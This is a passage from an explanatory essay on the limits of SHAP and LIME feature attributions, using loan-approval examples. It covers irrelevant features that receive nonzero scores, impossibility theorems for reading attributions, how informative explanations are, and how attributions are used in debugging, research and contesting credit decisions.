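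The three documents are the only minimal set of features that guarantees this result. Applying online is irrelevant to it, because she would also have avoided the call if she had applied in person. But if all 16 combinations are equally likely, applying online has a SHAP value of +0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 for each document. The program flags 3 of the 16 combinations, so the expected output is 0.19 before any feature is known. Learning that she applied online doubles it to 0.38, and also raises it when one or two of the documents are already known. It has no effect only when all three documents are already known.

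Marques-Silva and Huang rejected the argument that the positive sign marks applying online as a reason to flag her, which shouldn't be compared with the reasons not to. Applying online, they argued, plays no part in changing the prediction either. They also found that, for 11.65% of the functions they tested, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign on at least one input.

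### How often this happens

These figures come from all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes about a million predictions.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature with a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75 |
| Irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10 |
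| Relevant feature with a score of zero | 11.90% | 4 |
| Non-zero irrelevant feature and zero relevant feature together | 3.96% | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant feature ranked first | 1.90% | 0.2 |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the percentages of functions that fail at least once. Each function has 16 chances to fail, so these percentages make the problem look more common than it is for a single prediction.

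Most of these functions also don't resemble trained models. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* therefore reports on decision trees trained on six public datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features. Irrelevant features outranked relevant ones for between 3% and 59% of the inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half in three of the datasets. No relevant feature scored zero. But these datasets encode small logical rules, such as a parity check, in which features interact strongly, so the results don't show how often the ranking would be wrong for an ordinary lending model.

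The later proofs don't show this either. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that each failure can occur with arbitrarily many features. The phone-call rule, for example, works the same way with any larger number of documents. They also calculated a minimum for the number of functions in which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score. For ten features, that minimum is roughly 2⁵¹² out of 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, so the proven share is practically zero, though the true share may be far higher.

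Estimation adds further errors. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* found that the SHAP program ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs to the six trees.

### What the scores get right

Shapley's method correctly gives savings a score of −1/8. Learning that the applicant has no savings lowers her expected chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2 if we don't yet know about the guarantor, and changes nothing if we do. The score is the average of these two effects. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining database query results, compares SHAP with sufficient sets. SHAP averages the model's output over all the ways of filling in the unknown features, whereas a set of features is sufficient only if every way of filling in the others gives the same output. A feature can therefore shift the average without belonging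 to any minimal sufficient set.

This weakens the fourth step of the argument. Shapley's formula guarantees a value of zero only for features that never change the value function, and savings do change it, because they decide the outcome for anyone without a guarantor. SHAP therefore satisfies its mathematical guarantee, but describing that guarantee as "no influence on the prediction" is misleading to someone asking about one applicant.

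Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated the objection that the two measures are simply different, and replied that irrelevant features ought to count as unimportant. They also cited the result about minimal changes, but that result follows from the definition of a sufficient set, so it isn't independent support for their standard. The standard also overlooks how applying online exposes the applicant to a call in the phone-call example. Losing one document would get her flagged, but if she had applied in person, no missing document would have mattered. The positive SHAP value for applying online reflects that exposure.

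Other defenders of SHAP appeal to its record. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote one defence that cites the SHAP paper's more than 34,000 citations and the discoveries researchers have made with the method. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in publications that relied on SHAP. They are right about popularity, but their call for reassessment goes further than their evidence. Reassessment is reasonable for a study that assumed a prediction depended on a feature because SHAP ranked it highly, but much less so for one that used SHAP to find leads and then tested them in another way.

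### Models with more than two outputs

The first counterexamples all had yes-or-no outputs, so critics could ask whether the problem was limited to such outputs. *Explainability is Not a Game*, the 2024 version of the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a hypothetical college's model that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For non-honours students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban households, four for other arts students and none for the rest.

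For an honours student of science from an urban household, honours status alone guarantees a prediction of 1, yet its SHAP value is 0, while the urban household gets +0.08 and science gets −0.5. Honours status gets 0 because two opposite effects again cancel out. Learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number from 1.42 to 1 if it comes first, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if it comes after learning her subject.

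Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models, whose output never jumps, in which the feature that determines the prediction has a SHAP value of zero and the other feature has a nonzero value. For such models, the definition of a sufficient set needs a tolerance, the amount the output may change and still count as the same prediction. The choice of tolerance can change which features are relevant.

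### Scores that respect relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposed listing all minimal sufficient sets and scoring each feature by how often it appears in them, giving smaller sets more weight. Irrelevant features then score zero, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, returned to Shapley's formula and replaced the value function:

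v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature gets credit in an ordering only if the features before it don't guarantee the model's prediction but adding it does. Its score is provably zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The table applies both definitions to the examples above.

| Example | SHAP values | Scores from sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, savings | 0.375, −0.125 | 1, 0 |
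| Switch model: x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.125, 0.375, 0 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 |
| Applied online, each document | 0.17, −0.12 | 0, 0.33 |
| Honours, urban household, science | 0, 0.08, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |

This repairs all the failures in the earlier table, but the new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction, or by how much. They are also harder to compute. For one family of logical circuits, exact SHAP values take polynomial time, while Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the new scores is NP-hard.

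They also offered a repair that takes less computation. It runs ordinary SHAP on a different output, which is whether the model's prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with several output classes, the usual program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified program never did. In the college example, the modified output depends only on honours status, so the other features correctly get zero. But this repair isn't guaranteed to work. The guarantor model already has a yes-or-no output, so the change makes no difference and savings still get −1/8.

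*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopted the value function based on sufficient sets and developed a practical way to estimate the scores, implemented in a program called nuSHAP that samples orderings. For complex models, nuSHAP checks whether a set is sufficient using only a sample of inputs, which may be the training data, so the guarantee can be very weak. If nobody else in the data earns exactly 24,173, income alone counts as sufficient for that applicant, because no row has the same income and a different prediction.

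Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average similarity ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They reported "essentially no correlation" between the programs, but that description is too strong given the iris result and a similarity of about 0.7 on another dataset. The comparison shows that the new value function often changes the ranking, but it doesn't show which ranking is better.

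### Which kind of importance people mean

Even a relevant feature may not be important in the everyday sense. Suppose a bank approves applicants who are adults and earn enough. Suppose also that 99% of applicants are adults, half earn enough, and the two conditions are independent. An approved applicant had to meet both conditions, so the scores from sufficient sets are 0.5 each, but the SHAP values are about 0.50 for income and 0.01 for age. A lawyer asking what the approval required would want the equal scores, while a loan officer asking what set this applicant apart from the rest would want the SHAP values, because nearly all applicants are adults.

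A larger SHAP value means that a feature is more important in the loan officer's sense, as long as the reference data suit the comparison. But the prediction may have depended as much or more on a feature with a smaller value, and even a feature with a value of zero may have played a part.

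## What an attribution lets a reader conclude about a model

People usually read an attribution to learn about more than the prediction it explains. The rejected applicant in the loan example wants to know what the bank's model would predict if she had less debt, and an auditor wants to know what it predicts for people like her. A SHAP or LIME list contains no predictions for these other inputs, so the reader has to infer them from the scores. Two theoretical papers set limits on such inferences. One is about whether a reader can use the scores to answer a specific question about the model, and the other is about whether the scores rule out any pattern of predictions.

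### Reading an attribution as a hypothesis test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats the reader of an attribution as someone running a hypothesis test. The reader has a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a slightly smaller debt would raise a loan applicant's predicted chance of repaying. A test is any rule that turns the attribution scores into a yes or no, possibly with some randomness.

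The test's sensitivity is the probability that it returns yes when the true answer is yes. Its specificity is the probability that it returns no when the true answer is no. Since the reader doesn't know which model the bank has, each figure is for the model on which the test does worst. Someone who ignores the list and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two figures add up to 1 for any way of guessing without the list, so a test is useful only if its total is higher.

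Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any complete and linear attribution method and any moderately rich class of models, reading the scores can be no better than random guessing. Whatever rule the reader uses, its worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. It is linear if the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions, so that in an additive model each feature's score comes from its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions, and neural networks are easily rich enough for the theorem to apply.

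### One score, opposite behaviours

The proof uses models that have the same attribution but for which the reader's question has opposite answers. For example, suppose that a lending model uses only debt, that applicants' debts are spread evenly between 0 and 40,000, and that one applicant owes 14,000. A fifth of applicants owe between 10,000 and 18,000. In every row of the table, the model gives her a 0.40 chance of repaying, and its predictions for debts between 10,000 and 18,000 average 0.40.

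| Prediction as debt rises from 10,000 to 18,000 | Prediction for all other debts | Average prediction | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.44 to 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Rises from 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Stays at 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Falls from 0.44 to 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Falls from 0.44 to 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

Debt scores −0.20 under each of the first three models, but a slightly smaller debt would help her under the first, hurt her under the second and make no difference under the third. Suppose the reader's rule is to conclude from this score, with probability p, that a slightly smaller debt would help her. The rule's sensitivity is then at most p, because of the first model, and its specificity is at most 1 − p, because of the second, so the two cannot add up to more than 1. The score can also change sign while the model's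 behaviour near her debt stays the same, as in the last two rows.

These models jump at 10,000 and 18,000, but a neural network could replace the jumps with steep slopes. With more features, one can shape each feature's curve separately in the same way to reproduce a whole SHAP list. A linear model can't be shaped this way, because its slope near her debt is the same as everywhere else. If the reader knows that the model is linear and that her debt is below average, a negative score proves that a larger debt would raise the prediction.

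The reference data also matter. The score of −0.20 depends on distant predictions only because the bank compared her with applicants whose debts varied widely. If it had compared her only with people who owed between 10,000 and 18,000, the score would not have depended on those predictions.

The reader can still draw some conclusions despite the theorem. Exact interventional SHAP gives zero to any feature that the model ignores, so a score of −0.20 for debt proves that the model uses debt somewhere, though perhaps only for people quite unlike her. She can also work out the average prediction by subtracting the sum of the scores from her prediction. But she can't tell from either fact how a slightly smaller debt would affect her prediction.

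### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. One is recourse, which means finding what a person can change to get a better outcome, for example by examining how income affects the predicted probability of default. The other is detecting spurious features, for example by checking whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Both tasks require knowing how the prediction would respond to a change, and the table shows that an attribution score can't determine this.

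The proof relies on specially designed models, so it can't show how trained ones behave. In experiments on eight datasets, the impossibility result also applied to neural networks trained on real data. These experiments included LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover because LIME's usual settings don't make it complete.

Even so, the theorem compares an attribution with guessing on the worst possible model, and a reader may do better on others. Take the function f(x) = x³ − x again, with x spread evenly between −2 and 2. Its average is zero, so the SHAP value of x is f(x) itself. A reader who assumes the function is roughly a straight line would conclude that it rises with x wherever the score has the same sign as x, and falls elsewhere. That is correct for 79% of inputs. Random guessing would be correct for half of them, and always answering "rises" would be correct for 71%. The attribution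 helps a little here because the reader's assumption about the function's shape, though false, is close enough to be useful.

### Asking the model directly

A reader who has a definite question and access to the model can run it to look for the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that running the model repeatedly can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. To find out whether a smaller debt would get the applicant approved, the bank can resubmit her application with smaller debts chosen at random. If at least a tenth of those debts would lead to approval, 29 tries will find one with a probability of at least 95%. If only one in a hundred would, the bank needs 299 tries for the same probability. Both numbers are far below the 5,000 runs that LIME uses by default.

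Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, developed this idea into an alternative to attributions for people whom a model has turned down. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of the possible changes to that feature alone that would produce the outcome the person wants:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = wanted outcome ), for a random possible change a to feature j

People first have to specify which changes are possible. Age can't be changed at will, and an account holder also gets older as their account history gets longer. In an example from the paper, a model rejects a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1, while age scores 0.

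SHAP can highlight features that score 0 on this measure. Cheon and colleagues describe a dataset of 160 people for which the most accurate model approves only those who are under 60 and have savings of at least 60,000. The model approves a quarter of the 160 people, so its average output is 0.25. For an applicant who is over 60 and has savings below 60,000, the average falls to 0 once either her age or her savings are known. Age and savings therefore each get an exact interventional SHAP value of −0.125, although no amount of saving would change her result.

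The same thing happens with trained models. In one test on home-equity credit data, 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations contained no feature that could change the outcome on its own. Sometimes no such feature exists, so no explanation could have included one. Responsiveness scores identify these cases because they are all zero. The person then either cannot change the prediction at all or has to change several features together.

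Responsiveness scores are limited too, because they count every possible change equally. If savings of 60,000 to 70,000 would lead to approval but higher savings would not, the score would be low, even though the reader might find the smaller increase much easier to achieve. A list of the debt or savings amounts that would work is more useful to her than the score.

Direct querying also requires access to the model. The bank has that access and an auditor may too, but the applicant usually gets only a prediction and a list of attributions. The other paper examines the applicant's position.

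### What makes an explanation informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from what the recipient already knows about the model. This knowledge defines a class of functions, F, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. When the recipient learns the model's prediction for an input x₀, the possibilities narrow to F_predict, the functions in F that make the same prediction. When she also gets the explanation, they narrow to F_explain, the functions in F_predict that also match the model's explanation.

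An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, which means that the explanation rules out at least one function. This is a very weak requirement. For an explanation to be informative, it must also limit how the model can behave on other inputs. Draw a random sample S of n inputs and consider every combination of predictions that the remaining functions could give them. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that some combination was possible before the explanation and is impossible after it:

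Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

It is uninformative if, with probability 1, every combination that was possible before is still possible.

Suppose the applicant knows that the bank's model is a tree with a single yes-or-no question. It gives her a 0.35 chance, and her SHAP list has −0.25 for debt and zero for everything else. From the list, she can work out that the question is about debt and that the average prediction is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If a share p of applicants give the same answer as her and get 0.35, the rest must get 0.35 + 0.25/(1 − p), which is always more than 0.60. She can therefore conclude that nobody has a prediction of 0.50, which she couldn't have ruled out without the list.

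The prediction itself, offered as an "explanation", is perfectly faithful to the model but adds nothing. Günther and colleagues give a less obvious example of an empty explanation. A decision tree predicts the same value throughout each of its regions, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundaries. Reporting a gradient of zero at an input x₀ therefore rules out only trees with a boundary exactly through x₀. But one can move such a boundary very slightly without affecting any of the sampled inputs, so the explanation is uninformative even though it is non-trivial.

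An explanation can also be redundant because of what the reader already knows. If she knows that the model is linear and knows all its coefficients, she learns nothing from its gradient.

### Straight lines and slightly wiggly ones

For a linear function, one prediction and the gradient determine every other prediction. Günther and colleagues proved that the gradient becomes fully uninformative if the function may wiggle around a straight line, however slightly.

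Suppose that a model depends on income x, in thousands, and gives an applicant who earns 24,000 a 0.35 chance of repaying. Compare

f(x) = 0.35 + 0.01(x − 24)

g(x) = 0.35 + 0.01(x − 24) − 0.001 sin(30(x − 24))

The predictions of f and g never differ by more than 0.001, so no applicant would notice which one the bank was using. At an income of 24,000, the gradient of f is +0.01 per thousand and the gradient of g is −0.02. Another thousand a year would raise her chance by about 0.011, even though the gradient of g suggests that earning more would hurt her. Other wiggles could produce any gradient at her income without noticeably changing the predictions.

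A nearly linear model is still predictable, but a second prediction helps the applicant far more than the exact gradient does. If the applicant knows that the predictions stay within 0.001 of some straight line, a second prediction, for an income of 34,000, determines the slope of that line to within 0.0002 per thousand.

The general theorem says that gradients are informative only if something limits how quickly they can change. They are fully uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even with a cap on how steep the functions may be, and for the class of all polynomials. They become informative if the gradient can change by at most β times the distance moved, or if the polynomials have bounded degree and coefficients. The reason is the inequality

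| f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x) | ≤ (β/2) · ‖y − x‖²

which limits how far the function can depart from its local slope. Say the gradient at the applicant's income is +0.01 per thousand and the bank guarantees that β is at most 0.002. An increase of λ thousand must then change her chance by at least 0.01λ − 0.001λ². Earning 5,000 more is certain to raise it by at least 0.025, and any increase below 10,000 is certain to help. Without the guarantee, the same gradient promises nothing.

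Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is also informative when the guarantee covers only the area around the input, if the explanation gives the radius of that area and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. They connect these results with earlier findings that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while people can often make sense of the gradients of networks trained to withstand small changes to the image.

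### How far the gradient result covers LIME

Günther and colleagues list LIME among the methods that compute variants of gradients, and say that many of their negative results carry over to any explanation derived from the raw gradient. LIME's weights can't be derived from the raw gradient, because they come from predictions across a neighbourhood. In the income example, a straight line fitted to g over incomes from 19,000 to 29,000 has a slope of almost exactly +0.01, because the wiggles average out. LIME without binning shares the gradient's problem only as its neighbourhood shrinks and its weights approach the gradient.

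This helps with small fluctuations in the model's predictions, but a LIME weight is still a difference between averages over regions. Changing the predictions in tiny regions around a handful of applicants barely affects those averages, and changes elsewhere could offset what effect there is. The theorem about SHAP follows from the same kind of argument, so LIME is probably uninformative for very complex models too, although the paper doesn't state a theorem for LIME's weights.

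### SHAP on trees and additive models

The theorem on SHAP concerns exact interventional values and data with continuous features. SHAP is fully uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and for additive models whose curves are such trees. It is informative for trees whose depth has a known limit.

To prove the negative part, we build a tree that gives the applicant the same prediction and the same SHAP list but treats others differently. Her SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for inputs that share at least one of her exact feature values. If incomes and debts are continuous amounts, a randomly drawn applicant practically never has exactly her income or debt. We can therefore put each sampled applicant in a leaf small enough to exclude every input that shares a value with the original applicant, and give that leaf any prediction. The new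 leaves shift the average slightly, so we adjust the predictions in another region to restore it.

This adjustment works only if the model's outputs have room to change. If outputs cannot exceed 1 and the list implies an average of exactly 1, the model must predict 1 for practically everyone, so the list is informative however deep the tree is. The theorem as worded makes no exception for this extreme case, which hardly matters in practice.

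The result for additive models is more surprising, since SHAP values have their clearest meaning for these models. A score of −0.20 for debt means that the debt curve at 14,000 lies 0.20 below its average. But if the curve can jump any number of times, the reader can't infer anything from this about its height at 13,900. An additive model is simple in that it sums separate curves, but the reader also needs to know that each curve is simple.

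For trees of limited depth, the argument resembles the single-question example. A tree with K levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Matching the predictions on some samples takes all of these leaves, which fixes the tree's predictions everywhere else and therefore its average prediction. If that average differs from the one the SHAP list implies, no tree of that depth can produce both the list and those predictions.

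Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. SHAP is informative for these functions if every cell can occur in the data. But if two features are always equal and the average prediction is already known, SHAP is fully uninformative, because changing predictions for impossible inputs can change the SHAP values without changing the prediction for any input that can occur.

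### Why more explanations do not help

The negative theorems hold for any finite number of explanations. If an auditor already has a model's predictions for thousands of applicants, adding the SHAP list for each one doesn't rule out any combination of predictions for further applicants.

Lists for 10,000 applicants still don't determine the model's output for a new applicant, for the same reason that a single list doesn't. Each list depends on inputs that share a value with the applicant it explains, and a new applicant with continuous features almost surely shares no value with any of the 10,000. One can give her a leaf of her own and correct the average elsewhere without changing any of the lists. In an additive model, the lists supply 10,000 points on each curve, but the curve could have any shape between them. An auditor who joins the points with a smooth line is assuming that the curve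 is smooth, which more lists cannot prove.

Averages over the whole data distribution differ from individual attributions because they combine infinitely many explanations. A common practice is to discard features whose average absolute SHAP value is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every realistic input, because predictions for unrealistic inputs can hide the dependence. Discarding features this way becomes safe if one averages over inputs that combine each feature's values independently, including combinations that never occur in the data.

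### How much the theorems say about real models

Günther and colleagues regard explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional false lead does little harm. They don't conclude that explanations are wrong, but they see a problem when recipients expect conclusions they can rely on. Their theorems cover only tabular data. They also stress that a good explanation must be informative, but that this is far from sufficient. An explanation may be informative because it rules out some combination of predictions, even if nobody can identify that combination or cares about it.

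The paper's negative results depend heavily on requiring certainty. The paper also analyses anchors, which are rules such as "the model rejects people who owe more than 10,000 and earn less than 30,000". A rule with no exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. But a rule that holds for 95% of the people it covers counts as fully uninformative, because any of the sampled people might be among the exceptions. Yet using that rule to predict the result for a random person it covers would give the right answer 95% of the time.

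SHAP lists contain statistical evidence of this kind too. The applicant's list includes the model's average prediction, 0.60. If someone draws 1,000 applicants at random, the average of their predictions will fall between 0.55 and 0.65 with a probability of at least 98.6%, whatever the model is. The definition doesn't count this evidence, because after seeing the sample one can always design a tree that predicts 0.10 for all 1,000 people and still averages 0.60 over everyone else. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability reasoning to future research. It would justify some conclusions about averages, but the applicant couldn't use it to learn how the model would treat her if she had half the debt.

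Real data also differ from the theorem's assumptions. Age in years, the number of missed payments and the type of housing take only a few values, so many applicants share some of them with her, and the proof doesn't work as it stands. A model of such features resembles a function on a grid, for which SHAP is informative if every combination can occur. That helps little, because ten features of ten values each give a grid of ten billion cells, and in the proof an impossible combination arises only after the sample has covered all of them.

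The positive result for trees can be just as weak. A boosted model that sums 500 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 3,000. But a tree of that depth could have more than 10⁹⁰⁰ leaves, so knowing the limit hardly helps anyone predict what the model will do. The paper acknowledges that the definition classifies explanations as informative or not without measuring how much information they carry.

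The evidence is mixed on whether trained models behave as erratically as the theorems allow. In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in ordinary neural networks. Günther and colleagues give the example of a random forest whose classification changes almost as soon as the input moves away from the one being explained, although a single example doesn't show how common this is. But Selbæk and Hammer could rebuild models' predictions from SHAP scores averaged over ranges of each feature, which would hardly have worked if the predictions had jumped wildly within those ranges. Many models trained on tabular data are probably much less erratic than the theorems allow.

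But the applicant can't tell from her list of scores whether the bank's model is simple or smooth. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, F represents what the recipient knows, so a smooth model helps her no more than a jagged one if nobody has told her it is smooth. They therefore recommend that an explanation include information about the model's complexity or stability. For a shallow tree, the bank could state the depth. For a neural network, it could test and report how much the prediction and the scores change for applicants similar to her. Such a test can miss a narrow exception, but it would give her some grounds for using her scores as a guide to cases like her own.

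## Uses in debugging, research and contested decisions

People use SHAP and LIME to debug models, learn about the world from data, and challenge decisions. A developer who sees a suspicious feature ranked at the top by either method can test whether the model depends on it, so a false lead does little harm. A researcher who publishes the ranking as a finding, or an applicant who shows it to a bank as proof of a mistake, needs the ranking itself to justify the conclusion.

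### Debugging

The newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" got 94% of its test messages right, but when Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on 1,638 web pages about atheism or Christianity, it got 57.3% right. They trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It got 69.0% of the web pages right but 88.6% of the newsgroup test messages, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

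They then showed explanations of both classifiers to people hired online who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning specialists. Each person saw up to six words for each of six messages, and most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. LIME helped more than a simpler method that removes influential words until the prediction changes, but people also did well with that method, so some of the benefit may come from seeing any list of influential words.

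In a second experiment, ten people marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it once for each person, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this until they had 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the web pages rose even though no participant knew about those pages. It rose further when a program picked messages whose explanations together covered the most important words. People then removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 when the messages were chosen at random.

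The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

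| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These experiments are good evidence that LIME can help people find a fault that test accuracy hides. In both cases, a separate test on new web pages or photographs confirmed the fault. The husky study is weaker evidence about trust because it had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so they may have become more suspicious of any model. Nearly half had already thought of snow before they saw an explanation.

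Ribeiro and colleagues also gave an example of a reassuring explanation. When an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard. They wrote that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" because the network was not behaving unreasonably. But one sensible explanation is weak evidence about how the network handles other pictures. Unlike an alarming score, which a developer can follow up with a test, a reassuring one doesn't show where to look for a fault.

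*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, the SHAP package and a program that plots the curves of generalised additive models. The study observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to see how they used the tools to uncover common problems in data and models. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Snow in a photograph is much easier to recognise as a wrong reason for a prediction than an odd pattern in a chart of scores.

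In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), including LIME co-creator Ribeiro, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. For *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted false cues. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing this reliance when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also pointed to a false cue that the model did not use. Attributions are therefore more useful for checking a suspected fault than for showing that a model has none.

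### Research

Researchers often fit a black-box model to data, run SHAP or LIME on it, and report the scores as facts about customers or patients. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited either method and found 150 that had used one to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data. They claimed that a feature had a positive or negative effect, that one feature mattered more than another, or that a few mattered most. One paper used SHAP to explain what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and another recommended a model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

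Ragodos and colleagues tested all three kinds of claim on simulated data for which they knew each feature's marginal effect, meaning how much the outcome changes with that feature. They made the true relationships linear, reasoning that a method that failed on these was unlikely to succeed on complicated ones. SHAP and LIME scores typically did not match the effects, even in sign, and agreement worsened as the number of features grew. This happened even when the model predicted well and had all the relevant features, and the features were independent.

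For SHAP, the mismatch in sign follows from the definition. Suppose that each extra thousand of income raises the chance of repaying a loan by 0.01, and that a model has learned this perfectly. If the average income is 30,000, someone who earns 24,000 gets a SHAP score of

0.01 × (24 − 30) = −0.06

A researcher who takes the sign as the direction of the effect would conclude that income lowers this person's chance. If incomes are spread symmetrically around the average, half of all people get a score with the "wrong" sign. SHAP was bound to fail the test, because its scores compare a person with the average and were never meant to be slopes. The test was still worth doing, because published papers had read the scores as slopes.

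One remedy that Ragodos and colleagues propose is to divide each score by the feature's distance from its average. This gives the right answer here, since −0.06 / −6 is +0.01, but it fails for someone with exactly the average income, whose score is zero whatever the effect. Averaging explanations over several accurate models and changing some of LIME's settings also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. No remedy removed the problem completely.

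Even a perfect explanation of a model would not establish how the world works. The model may not match the data if it relies on one of two correlated features and ignores the other. A pattern in the data also may not show what would happen if someone changed a feature. For example, an accurate explanation of the pneumonia model that Lipton describes would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, even though asthma itself did not protect patients.

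Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers may use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about data but not to confirm them. For example, a hotel chain whose SHAP chart ranks breakfast highly could improve breakfast at a random half of its hotels and compare the guests' ratings. If the ratings do not change, the chain has spent money on a trial, but anyone who waited for the result has avoided drawing a false conclusion from the chart.

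### Contesting a decision

A rejected loan applicant may accept the decision and ask what she could change, or she may argue that it was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) studies the second case, using the bank's own policy as the standard. If the bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds a threshold, a rejection is mistaken when the true chance of repaying for people with the applicant's features is above that threshold.

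LIME seems to offer her an argument. Suppose everyone agrees that asking for a larger loan should not improve an applicant's chances, but LIME gives the loan amount a positive weight. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that such a conflict can show that the model's estimated probability is wrong somewhere near her. The proof requires the common-sense rule to be correct, and LIME must vary the features independently and keep every copy close to her. The surrogate must also fit well enough that

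average squared error of the surrogate < variance of the loan amount's own term in it

LIME's default copies for tabular data range over the whole training set, so with those settings the error could concern someone quite unlike her.

An error nearby does not make the decision about her wrong. In one of their examples, the true probability is p(x) = x, and the model predicts 2x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x from 0.5 up. For a person at x = 0.6, LIME gives a weight of −2 with a perfect fit, although the true probability rises with x. The model predicts 0.8 instead of 0.6, but both are above the threshold of 0.5, so the person still gets the right decision, as does everyone within 0.1 of them. That person is approved and has nothing to contest, but the same problem can affect a rejection. With a threshold of 0.9, the model would reject an applicant at 0.65, and so would a bank that knew the true probabilities.

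They also found a conflict of this kind in a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree rejected someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, and LIME gave the loan amount a weight of +0.06. The mistake might be the approval at 1,382 rather than the rejection at 1,344. They had let the tree grow without limit to illustrate overfitting, and it was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone.

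The table compares this with the other evidence they considered.

| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| LIME weight that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb | The model's probability is wrong for someone nearby |
| A very similar applicant would get the opposite decision, and both deserve the same one | One of the two decisions is wrong |
| Equally good models disagree about her | Some of those models are wrong about her |
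| Her recorded data are wrong, and the correct data reverse the decision | Her decision is wrong, if the model is otherwise right |
| New information outweighs what the model considered | Her decision is wrong given everything now known |

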